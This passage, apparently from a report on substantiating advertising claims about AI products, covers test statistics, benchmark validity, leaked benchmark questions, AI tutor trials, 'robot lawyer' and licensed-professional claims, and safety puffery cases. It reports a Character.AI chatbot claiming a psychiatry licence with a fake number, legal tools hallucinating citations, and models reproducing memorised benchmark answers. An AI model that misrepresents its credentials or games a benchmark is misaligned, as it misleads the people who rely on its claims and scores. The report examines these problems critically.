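| Scoring | The assistant points to the clause | Flagging a page counted as finding every clause on it |
| Comparison group | None for "finds 95%"; for "better than a lawyer", lawyers working as they normally do | Law students with two minutes per page |
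| Date | The result is current | The test came before the last two updates |

Not every mismatch matters. Results from Ohio leases probably hold for Indiana leases, but results from typed pages may not hold for phone photographs, because the assistant has to read the words before it can judge them. If one does matter, the maker can run a new test or narrow the claim to what it tested.

Scoring is the easiest point to overlook. Suppose two lawyers mark the risky clauses in the same contracts, agreeing on 150 and disagreeing about another 50. If the assistant's maker drops those 50, it is probably dropping the hardest cases, and the result will be flattering. The maker should decide how to treat disagreements before it sees the assistant's results.

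### What 190 out of 200 shows

Suppose the maker draws customers' contracts at random, the lawyers mark 200 risky clauses and the assistant flags 190 of them. Its rate is 95%, but a test on 200 other clauses would probably give a slightly different figure. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the test. Here the interval runs from about 91% to 97%.

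The maker can therefore say that the assistant "found 190 of 200 risky clauses in our test", and "about 95%" seems fair. It can't say "at least 95%", because the true rate could easily be 92%. To support that claim with 200 clauses, the assistant would have to find 197 of them. A bigger test with the same success rate wouldn't help, because 1,900 out of 2,000 gives an interval of about 94% to 96%, which still starts below 95%.

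One of the six Pfizer factors is the evidence that experts would expect, and a statistician would expect a confidence interval here, although none of the factors mentions one.

The calculation also assumes that the assistant's errors on different clauses are independent. If the 200 clauses come from only 20 contracts, and one landlord's odd wording causes ten errors, the true uncertainty is greater than calculated.

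### Errors that one figure hides

An assistant that flagged every clause in every contract would find 100% of the risky ones, so the maker also needs to count false alarms. Suppose the test contracts contain 5,000 clauses, of which 4,800 are harmless, and the assistant flags 480 of the harmless ones.

| Tool | Risky clauses found | Harmless clauses flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract assistant | 190 of 200 | 480 of 4,800 | 90.2% |
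| A tool that flags everything | 200 of 200 | 4,800 of 4,800 | 4% |
| A tool that flags nothing | 0 of 200 | 0 of 4,800 | 96% |

The tool that does nothing has the highest overall accuracy of the three, because most clauses are harmless. The contract assistant is much more useful, but about seven in ten of its warnings are false. A buyer who has to check 670 warnings to find 190 real problems might not think "finds 95% of risky clauses" was a fair description of the product.

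Some misses may also do more damage than others. Suppose 20 of the 200 risky clauses are personal guarantees, which can lead to an owner losing their house, and the assistant misses six of these. It has then found 98% of the other clauses but only 70% of the guarantees.

Even separate figures for misses and false alarms can mislead if buyers don't know how common the problem is. Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays, 200 (2%) of them AI-written, through a detector that is right 98% of the time on both AI-written and human text. The detector catches 196 of the AI-written essays. It also flags 2% of the 9,800 human essays, another 196, so half of the flagged essays were written by the students themselves.

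If half of the essays were AI-written, 98% of the detector's flags would be correct. A larger share of the same detector's flags would be wrong in a class where few students cheat, so a seller that advertises "98% accurate" to teachers should tell them how often a flag will be wrong in such a class.

### Claims about very rare errors

Pieces Technologies advertised fewer than one severe error in 100,000. Suppose a company tests such a claim by checking *n* cases, and the true error rate is *p*. The chance that it finds no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. A company that finds no errors in *n* cases can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three.

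Supporting a claimed rate below one in 100,000 requires an *n* of about 300,000 with no severe errors. If the company finds one, it needs about 474,000 cases in total. At the earlier hospital example's rate of half an hour per record and $150 an hour, checking 300,000 summaries once would take 150,000 hours and cost $22.5 million.

A company could use software to check the summaries, but it would then need to know how many severe errors the software misses. It could instead make a weaker claim, which would cost less to support. If doctors check 3,000 summaries and find no severe errors, the company can advertise a severe error rate below one in 1,000.

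### What a benchmark score measures

Developers of general AI models often cite scores on published benchmarks. Whether a score supports a claim depends on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks by having 29 experts examine papers from six leading conferences.

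About 78% of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review omits benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and there is little reason to think those are better.

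Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. They consider it a generally valid test of grade-school maths but want more clarity when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. An advertiser could similarly stretch "solves 95% of grade-school maths problems" into "reasons like a mathematician".

Two benchmarks that measure the same quality should rank AI models in much the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, eight of which they later excluded. The rankings from "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks agreed about as closely across the two labels as within each one. A company that advertises a lead in reasoning may therefore have shown only that its model is better in general.

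Bias benchmarks often disagreed with each other. BBQ, one of the best known, includes questions such as who is strong when Maria and John both go to the gym. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

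They caution that weak agreement does not prove a benchmark is bad, because "bias" may cover several things. But an advertiser who calls a product "unbiased" without explaining the term still has a problem, because under Ferguson's reasoning in the IntelliVision case, one benchmark would not be enough to support that claim.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that readers take "state of the art" to mean more than the best average score on a benchmark. Oh took ten public leaderboards, compared the top models in pairs and counted a lead as fragile if it failed any of three tests:

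- The average lead was more than negligible compared with how much it varied between tasks.
- The leader won on more than 60% of the tasks.
- The leader stayed ahead after the removal of up to a fifth of the tasks.

The share of fragile leads ranged from 39% on a leaderboard for language models to 75% on one for forecasting. An invented example shows how a lead can be fragile. Assistant A finds 99% of risky clauses in leases and 80% in each of four other kinds of contract, while assistant B finds 85% in leases and 82% in each of the others. A has the higher average, 83.8% against 82.6%, but B is better at the other four kinds of contract and would suit a customer who never signs leases better.

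Most "state-of-the-art" claims could still be true despite these figures, because Oh compared every pair of top models, not just first place with second, and a model with a fragile lead is still ahead. But on the language-model leaderboard, fragile leads were most common among the top ten, where companies are most likely to boast. Oh suggests writing "ranks first on this benchmark" and adding how often the model wins and by how much. That wording would also suit an advertisement, because it claims only what the seller can show.

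### Leaked questions and selective results

AI models learn from web text, which may include a benchmark's questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this can happen, from copies of the test files to blog posts that explain the solutions. Developers can delete exact copies, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions may remain.

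*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a direct test on four base models, which are models that have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of these were in the prompt.

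ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the problems in the programming benchmark HumanEval, along with their official solutions. One reproduction included a typo from the original. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last among the four models.

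The lower score is a harsh estimate, since the model might have solved some of those questions without having seen them. But the method counts only word-for-word matches, so it will miss other leaks. The problem is also far from universal, as DeepSeek's base model lost only 1.5 points.

A finished model's score can also depend on its familiarity with the test. The same researchers ran Kimi K3.1 Pro on 89 programming tasks and then on slightly altered versions, and its success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may have made some tasks harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop. But a buyer's own work will resemble the altered tasks more than the published ones.

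A company cannot easily prove that its test has not leaked. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies, which found that no method of detecting leaks is reliable in all settings. The maker of the contract assistant would do better to test on private contracts that nobody has put online, with its customers' permission.

A company can also mislead buyers with genuine results by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose the maker builds five versions of the assistant, each of which really finds 93% of risky clauses, and tests each version on a different set of 200. By luck alone, the best of the five results will average about 95%. If the maker advertises that result and leaves out the other four, it will usually overstate how well the assistant performs.

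Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, give two examples from large developers. In one, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. A table that combines the best scores of several models does not describe any single model that users can download.

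The other example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems that OpenAI used to promote its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI had paid Epoch AI to create the benchmark, but neither disclosed this until the o3 announcement. They had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. These facts don't show that the score was wrong, but a reader would have wanted to know them before treating the benchmark as independent.

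### Claims about outcomes

Some advertisements promise buyers an outcome, such as higher grades. A test of the software alone cannot support this promise, because the outcome also depends on whether people use the product and what they would have done without it. Three randomised trials of AI tutors, reported in 2026, show how much the setting matters.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. In half the classes, students worked in pairs with Gemini's Guided Learning feature for about two lessons a week, which their teachers had planned around it. An outside company wrote and ran the exams. After eight weeks, students in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than students in the other classes, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval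 ran from 0.027 to 0.488.

Google told the public in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* that students had made gains "equivalent to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning progress". "Typical" here refers to progress in low- and middle-income countries, where students often learn little in a year. Applying the same conversion to the ends of the confidence interval gives a range of about two months to about three years. The public figure leaves out most of this uncertainty, although readers could mistake it for the full range.

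The trial is good evidence that the combination of Gemini, teachers and lesson plans worked in those schools. Google writes that the teachers' contributions were as essential as Gemini. Students who started out stronger gained more. A parent in London who buys a subscription for a struggling child doesn't get the teacher or the lesson plan. Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* introduces this trial and another study as showing the "positive profound effect AI can have on learning", a phrase that doesn't mention teachers.

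*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. In randomly chosen grades, students who were behind in maths practised on Khan Academy, an online learning site, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which often included other software. The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year.

The trial's result is about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without the tutor. Almost every student tried Khanmigo, but the median student sent it a message in only 17% of the practice sessions in which they made a mistake. Since no group used Khan Academy with the tutor switched off, the trial cannot show what the tutor added. It could support a claim about the programme, but the claim "our AI tutor raises maths scores" would need such a group.

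Khan Academy had no part in running the study. Its founder, Sal Khan, focuses on a larger figure, the 0.14 standard deviations that Oreopoulos and Low estimate for a full year of active participation. "That's the number I want to anchor on," he writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. He explains where the number comes from, so his argument is fair in a blog post. A school district deciding whether to buy the programme should expect something closer to 0.06 or 0.08, because some of its students will leave the programme or hardly practise.

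In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors at a large American university, with 2,379 students, to have an AI tutor on their course websites or not. Access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course and by 0.29 across all courses, though the statistical support for the second figure was weaker.

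In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, the education professor Bartanen (2026) doubts that the tutor caused the average drop in grades of 0.29 standard deviations. Only about 15% of students with access ever used it, and just two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students instead of simply answering them. If the tutor had harmed only the students who used it, their grades would have had to fall by almost two standard deviations to produce that average, which is hard to believe. With only 30 instructors, differences in how they taught or graded may explain part of the result.

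So the trial is weak evidence that AI tutors do harm, but a seller could not use it to claim that adding a tutor to a course improves grades. By contrast, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports gains in trials with 7,200 students, whose instructors designed AI tools for their own classes.

| Trial | Wording the result could support | Wording it could not support |
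|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | "Raised maths scores in an eight-week trial in Sierra Leone, in lessons planned by trained teachers" | "Raises your child's maths scores" |
| Tennessee | "Students who practised on Khan Academy with its AI tutor gained slightly more than students in their usual remedial lessons" | "Our AI tutor raises maths scores" |
| American university | None that would help a seller | "Add our tutor to your course and grades will rise" |

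The contract assistant's maker would face the same problem if it advertised that customers "sign safer contracts". The assistant might find 95% of risky clauses but raise so many false warnings that users ignore them. To support the claim, the maker would have to compare the contracts that similar businesses signed with and without the assistant.

### What to keep on file

A seller should collect its evidence in a substantiation file before the advertisement runs. Workado's consent order gives a minimum for one company, and Bean and colleagues offer a longer checklist, though they wrote it for researchers who design benchmarks. Put together and adapted to advertising, they suggest a file with:

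- the exact wording of the claim, a copy of the advertisement and the measurable sentence that the maker tested;
- the product version, its settings and the name and version of any model from another company;
- where the test cases came from, how staff chose them and why the model is unlikely to have seen them;
- the scoring rules, with the date when staff fixed them, who applied them and how often the scorers disagreed;
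- the full results, including false alarms, serious misses, confidence intervals and scores for each main type of customer;
- every other test the company ran on the same question, including those that went badly;
- the name of the person who compared the results with the advertisement, and the date they approved it.

The last item matters because the FTC expects a seller to have both held its evidence and relied on it. The raw outputs belong in the file too, so someone who disagrees with the scoring can redo it.

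### When an update makes the evidence stale

If an advertisement stays up after an update, its claim presumably applies to the new version too. The old test result may not support that claim, even if newer models are better on average, because the claim is about one task, and an update that reduces false alarms can easily increase misses.

The tutoring trials show how quickly evaluation results can become outdated. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro six weeks into the Sierra Leone trial, so the result does not measure the effect of either version alone. In January 2026, during the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo to open by default, and it has since rolled out a broader redesign. Students may use the new version more, but the trial cannot show whether they learn more from it.

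The maker of the contract assistant needs a new test whenever it changes the model, the instructions the model receives or the threshold for flagging a clause, but not when it only changes the colour of a button. Suppose it runs the new version on the original 200 clauses and the assistant finds 180. The confidence interval is now about 85% to 93%, so the maker should withdraw the claim of "about 95%". It should also add new contracts to each test, because engineers who keep seeing the same 200 clauses will tune the product to them.

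Evidence can become outdated even if the product is never updated. The maker may start selling to builders, whose contracts look nothing like shop leases, or a new law may make a harmless clause risky. Published benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that once the best systems can all answer the easy questions, only the hardest ones still separate them. A correct score of 97% may then give a buyer almost no reason to choose one product over another.

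If the assistant runs on another company's model, that company may change the model without telling anyone. The assistant's maker should ask for a fixed version or advance notice of changes, and run a small set of test contracts every week in case it gets neither.

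## Claims of professional expertise

An AI company that calls its product a lawyer or a doctor makes several claims at once. Suppose the maker of the contract assistant advertises it as "your own lawyer for $30 a month". A bakery owner with a new lease could reasonably expect four things from the product.

| What the title implies | In the owner's case | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
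| Knowledge | The assistant knows when a court will enforce a personal guarantee | Scores on legal questions with known answers |
| Judgement on the client's facts | It asks whether the owner has a house to lose, and advises accordingly | Results with real clients, who leave things out |
| Knowing when to refuse | It sends the owner to a specialist if the landlord has already gone to court | Tests that include cases it should turn down |
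| Accountability | The owner can complain to a licensing body or sue over bad advice | A licence, insurance or a contract that accepts liability |

Professional exam questions usually supply every fact the candidate needs, so a high score can't show that an AI assistant would ask for a missing one. Accountability depends on who has agreed to answer for the assistant's mistakes, which no test of the software can show.

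A person's result on a professional exam is often a fair guide to their other qualifications. Someone who passes a bar exam has usually spent years at law school and must follow professional rules once licensed. Software can pass the same exam without that training or those obligations, so buyers who judge it as they would a person may expect too much.

### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay advertised its subscription, which at one point cost $36 every two months, as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company told customers that they could sue anyone at the press of a button. It promised "ironclad" demand letters, as well as leases and prenuptial agreements tailored to each customer. It also warned people against "iffy" letter templates, saying that legal matters required proper knowledge.

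The company's website quoted the Los Angeles Times as saying that the robot lawyer's abilities were "astonishingly similar" to those of human lawyers. The quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site where the newspaper lets young people publish their writing.

The FTC alleged that the software did far less. A customer who wanted to sue over an assault had to describe it in a short phrase. If the customer then added questions or concerns, the chatbot thanked them by name and explained how to edit their profile. The service produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning about going to court. A lawyer would at least have asked when the assault happened, because a client who waits too long can lose the right to sue.

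The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had not tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. Its employees had not checked the quality of most of the documents and advice, and the company had not hired any lawyers to do so. The FTC also alleged that none of the company's technology had been trained on a comprehensive, current collection of American law.

Two other claims were easier to disprove. DoNotPay said it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, but it could not. It also advertised features, such as a customised residential lease, that its subscription did not include at the time.

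California's state bar began investigating the company in November 2021 for practising law without a licence, and in January 2022 the company's chief executive promised to stop using the phrase "world's first robot lawyer". The FTC still found the phrase in Apple's and Google's app stores in November 2023.

The main charge was that the comparison with a human lawyer was false, misleading or unsubstantiated, so the FTC did not have to show that a lawyer would have written better letters. In the FTC's view, the comparison implied that the service applied the law to each customer's situation, used legal expertise to avoid problems such as missed deadlines, and found violations on websites and advised on fixing them. These are mostly claims about judgement, so a high score on a legal quiz would not have rebutted the charge.

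DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order 5–0 in January 2025. The company had to pay $193,000, about what 900 customers would have paid for a year's subscription at $36 every two months. It also had to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023.

The order bars DoNotPay from claiming that a product works like a human lawyer, or performs any professional service as a professional would, without evidence that meets the standards of the relevant field. The FTC defined professional services broadly enough to include medicine, psychology, teaching and scientific research. Like Workado, DoNotPay must also keep any tests and complaints that contradict its claims. The FTC (2025) rejected campaign groups' requests for disclaimers about inaccurate legal advice and for audits before and after each product's release, and it later rejected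 requests for stronger terms in the Workado case too.

The order doesn't describe a test that would let DoNotPay use the word "lawyer" again. A good test might give 100 people's real legal problems, described in their own words, to both the software and several lawyers. Other lawyers would grade the advice without knowing its source, and count missed deadlines and cases that the software should have turned down. If the software did as well as the lawyers, the company would have good evidence of the advice's quality, but it would still have to tell customers who was responsible for errors.

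The FTC was not defending the legal profession's monopoly. In the notice published with the proposed order (FTC, 2024), Ferguson wrote that his vote did not endorse the state bar's accusation of unlicensed practice. He doubted that the public would benefit from aggressively enforcing that monopoly against software that gave accurate advice, or against a weaker product that was honestly advertised.

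### Research tools sold as "hallucination-free"

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate American legal research, were selling AI tools to lawyers, who could judge legal work, unlike most of DoNotPay's customers. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted legal content.

Both companies used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database and a language model writes an answer from the documents found. This method can fail if the search finds the wrong case or the model misreads the right one.

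*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these tools with 202 questions. These included bar exam questions, questions about disagreements between courts, recent changes in the law and simple facts about cases, and questions based on a mistaken premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test so that they could not later pick the ones that made the tools look bad.

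The researchers graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated something false or cited a source that did not support it. A fourth person, working only from the written rules, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
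| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | About 20% | 62% | About 17% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4, the general-purpose model used for comparison. GPT-4 was a fairly weak baseline because it had no legal database to search and had instructions not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

Ask Practical Law AI failed to give a complete answer to 62 of every 100 questions, and about 17 of the remaining 38 answers contained a hallucination. Although it often refused to answer, it did not reliably refuse the questions it would get wrong. A lawyer who took its refusals on hard questions as a sign of caution would have trusted its other answers too much.

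LexisNexis could defend its "hallucination-free" slogan by reading it narrowly, to mean only that the cited documents exist. When a researcher asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it linked to a real case by a different judge, which would meet that standard. Magesh and colleagues argue that by the same standard, a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question and never hallucinate.

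The FTC's rule about claims with two reasonable meanings would make that defence risky. Many lawyers would expect a hallucination-free citation to support the sentence it follows, especially since LexisNexis said they could rely on its answers "with confidence". The company later said it was promising sound links, not perfection. That is more accurate, but the company should have made it clear in the original claim.

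The researchers chose some questions to probe known weaknesses, so the error rates do not estimate how often the tools failed in everyday use. The rates are also out of date, because LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test and language models have improved greatly since 2024.

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, has since compared legal products with practising lawyers. In its February 2025 report, the lawyers beat the tools at redlining (marking proposed changes on a contract). In its October 2025 report on legal research, three specialised products and ChatGPT all scored higher than the lawyers. A seller could reasonably cite such a result to claim that its product "outscored lawyers on research questions", but not that it replaces a lawyer, because the products were given the questions and did not have to work out which ones to ask.

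### Medical knowledge and medical advice

The gap between knowing the answer and helping a client is easier to see in medicine. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* cites a randomised study by the Oxford Internet Institute of more than 1,200 people, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Participants read a description of a patient's symptoms and decided what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some used a chatbot, while a control group used whatever they normally would.

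When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than the control group. Some model users left out important symptoms, and some didn't follow good suggestions.

The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But the result seriously weakens the case for advertising "a doctor in your pocket" based on exam scores. A company would have to test the product with patients to support that claim.

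### Chatbots that claim to have a licence

The FTC would let a company compare its software with a doctor if the company had enough evidence. State licensing laws are stricter about titles, because a licence is a legal status and software can't gain it through test scores.

California's rules against posing as a doctor or nurse explicitly covered only people and corporations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025). The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), in force since January 2026, extends them to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses a protected title. The law also forbids wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice.

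The California law covers a system's "functionality" as well as its advertising, so a company can violate it through what its chatbot tells users. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. If a chatbot told 1,000 people that it was a registered nurse, the company could face 1,000 violations, even if the chatbot's advice was excellent.

The law covers only health professions, so it would not apply to a "robot lawyer". It's unclear whether the law covers "doctor-level advice", which compares the product with a doctor without saying that it is one. The FTC would want evidence for that phrase either way.

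Pennsylvania is relying on an older law, its Medical Practice Act. A state investigator opened an account on Character.AI, where users create chatbot characters for others to talk to, and searched for "psychiatry". One result was "Emilie", described as a "Doctor of psychiatry", which already had about 45,500 user interactions, according to Cooley (2026). The Shapiro Administration says the chatbot claimed to have a Pennsylvania licence and gave a fake number.

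In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2026), filed in May, the state asked for an order to stop the company's chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. The company could argue that a user, not the company, called Emilie a doctor. That argument is weaker for the licence number if the company's model made the number up during the conversation.

The court does not appear to have ruled. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, which pauses most private lawsuits but generally doesn't stop a state from enforcing its regulations. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a coalition of states told the bankruptcy court two days later that any buyer should remove characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or attorneys.

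Some states have gone further and restricted the service itself. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Illinois prohibits using chatbots to help make clinical decisions in mental health care, according to Faegre Drinker's *The Risks of Using GenAI for Mental Health Services* (2025). Such a ban applies even if a company proves that its chatbot works or advertises it more modestly.

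Disclaimers may not protect companies either. In May 2026 the New York Senate passed a bill that would stop companies from escaping liability by telling users they are talking to a chatbot. Dechert (2026) reports that penalties could reach $15,000 a day. The bill then still needed the Assembly's approval.

These laws prevent a chatbot from claiming to be accountable in the way a professional is, but they don't give users a substitute for that accountability. A patient harmed by a psychiatrist can complain to a medical board and sue for malpractice. ChatGPT users have to try less settled legal theories. One family is suing OpenAI over their son's overdose, alleging that ChatGPT recommended a mixture of Xanax and kratom (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026). As of October 25, 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury,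 according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records on an app maker's website.

### "PhD-level" intelligence

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking to a "PhD-level expert" on any topic. No licensing board protects the phrase "PhD-level". A year later the FTC's draft on AI accuracy quoted a broader industry slogan, "Like an expert in your pocket", which mentions no field or qualification.

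OpenAI had been more careful in September 2024, when it reported that its o1 model had beaten people with doctorates on a benchmark of difficult science questions. It added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. OpenAI's later comparison with an expert on any topic did not include a similar explanation of what the evidence covered.

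The newer claims have some substance. AI models have now proved major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and computers have checked the proofs. Most people with a doctorate in mathematics will never prove anything as important, so "PhD-level" may understate what the best systems can do in that field.

A proof is unusually good evidence because its correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it or how many earlier attempts failed. But a developer may have used a model that it doesn't sell, or spent far more computing power on the problem than a subscriber's question will get. Most expert work also has no equivalent of a proof checker. For example, a historian can't run a program to find out which of two unreliable witnesses to believe.

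| Advertised task | What a proof of a major theorem shows |
|---|---|
| Proving new theorems | Strong evidence, if customers get the same system and a similar amount of computing power |
| Finding mistakes in someone else's proof | Some evidence, but the developer should test it on flawed proofs |
| Teaching mathematics to a beginner | Little, because the developer would have to measure what students learn |
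| Advising a patient about medicines | Almost nothing |

"On any topic" is the hardest part of the GPT-5 claim to support. Human experts specialize, and a good physicist will refer a medical question to a doctor. To show that a model has a PhD's expertise in everything, a developer would need results from many fields, including ones where experts disagree about the right answer. A company can support a narrower claim, such as "can prove research-level theorems," if its released model has done so.

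## Claims of safety

A safety claim may be a vague assurance, a comparison or a statement about a particular test. The maker of the contract assistant could write any of these:

- "Safe AI for your business" is vague enough that a court might well call it puffery.
- "Safer than pasting your lease into a chatbot" compares two products, so someone could test it once the maker said which danger it had in mind.
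- "Leaked no customer's contract in 500 attempted attacks" reports a test, and the maker must have run that test and got that result.

The claim that a product is "safe" is harder to classify as puffery or deception than the claim that it is "smart", because people have more reason to rely on a claim of safety. Some judges take this into account, while others treat a boast about safety like any other boast.

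### Uber's "safest rides on the road"

In 2015 nineteen California taxi companies sued Uber over its safety advertising. In *L.A. Taxi Cooperative, Inc. v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2015), federal judge Jon Tigar dismissed "going the distance to put people first" and "background checks you can trust" as puffery. But he thought other statements could be tested, including claims that Uber set the "strictest safety standards possible" and that its background checks were often more rigorous than those for taxi drivers. A reasonable consumer who read these statements together could conclude that an Uber ride was statistically less likely to end in harm.

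Uber argued that it had only described its aspirations. In one disputed sentence, it said it was "committed to improving the already best in class safety" of its platform. Tigar answered that adding words such as "committed to" does not automatically protect a claim. That seems right, because Uber was promising an improvement but also asserting that its safety was already the best.

A year later in Brooklyn, Judge Frederic Block dismissed a similar suit against Uber by two car-service companies. He found the tone of Uber's statements "boastful and self-congratulatory" (quoted in Tushnet 2016, *XYZ Two Way Radio Service v. Uber Technologies, Inc*). He reasoned that if Uber had literally set the strictest standards possible, it could not also "improve them every day", as it promised. He treated Uber's comparison of its background checks with those for taxi drivers as more like a factual claim,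 but found that it was not false, partly because Uber had qualified it with the word "often".

In *XYZ Two Way Radio Service, Inc. v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2017), the car-service companies asked Judge Block to reconsider his decision, arguing that safety claims are an exception to the puffery rule. He replied that there is no such exception.

Both judges had a point, because "strictest possible" is hard to take literally, but "safest ride" has a natural meaning for passengers, and a researcher could test it by comparing injuries and assaults per million trips. The court in the California case never decided whether Uber's rides were safer, because the taxi companies dropped their suit.

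Where a company makes a safety claim can matter as much as its wording. An Uber spokesman told a television station that he was confident every Uber ride was "safer than a taxi". A trial court treated such remarks to journalists as protected speech on a matter of public concern, not advertising (Tushnet, 2021, *Uber avoids taxi suit because of causation problems*). By contrast, another ruling let taxi companies challenge the name of Uber's "Safe Rides Fee", a charge on customers' receipts (Tushnet, 2017, *Uber can't get taxi false advertising case dismissed on 12(b)(6)*). An AI executive who calls a model safe in an interview may therefore have more legal protection than a company that sells a "Safe Mode" subscription.

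### Two car seats in New York

In spring 2026, two federal judges in New York reached different results, within three weeks of each other, in cases involving two manufacturers of child car seats. Both manufacturers had recalled their seats over faulty harnesses.

Nuna said its Rava car seat "exceeds American safety standards" and that it regularly sent its products to accredited, independent laboratories. On March 30, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel ruled in *Ricardo Moncada v. Nuna Baby Essentials, Inc* that a reasonable consumer could take these statements as facts, even though Nuna had not named a standard. He dismissed the phrases "unwavering security" and "reliable anchor" as puffery.

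On April 17 another judge dismissed a suit over a car seat advertised as having the "highest standard of safety". He reasoned that claiming to set the highest standards differs from claiming to sell the safest product, because standards describe a plan rather than its result. Tushnet objects that this requires consumers to read like lawyers. A parent who sees that phrase on a car seat is surely thinking about the seat, not the manufacturer's plans.

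Frederic Block also judged the second case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Infant Car Seat Maker Defeats Proposed Safety Defect Class Suit* (2026). Two of the rulings most favourable to sellers therefore come from the same judge, so they may be a weaker guide to how other courts would decide.

The wording also differed, as Nuna had mentioned tests and a legal minimum, while the other company had mostly praised itself. A February ruling on an automatic litterbox that killed a cat fits the same pattern. Tushnet reports that the seller had called the litterbox "safe" and said it would stop automatically when a cat was inside, and that the judge let the claims proceed.

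An AI company that claims to "exceed safety standards" takes a bigger risk than Nuna did. Car seats have to meet federal standards, so Nuna could at least show which requirements it had exceeded. The United States has no general safety standard for AI models, so an AI company would struggle to identify the standards it claimed to exceed.

### What AI developers say about safety

AI developers' safety statements range from general descriptions to checkable promises. The FTC's July 2026 draft quotes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". The other three statements below concern Character.AI. The television station WDRB reports that Kentucky attributes the first to the company's marketing. The other two come from a joint statement with families' lawyers that Bond (2026) reported for NPR.

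| Statement | How a court might classify it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe, accurate, and secure" | "Safe" alone is probably puffery, unless the page says what the model is safe from | Results for the dangers the page mentions |
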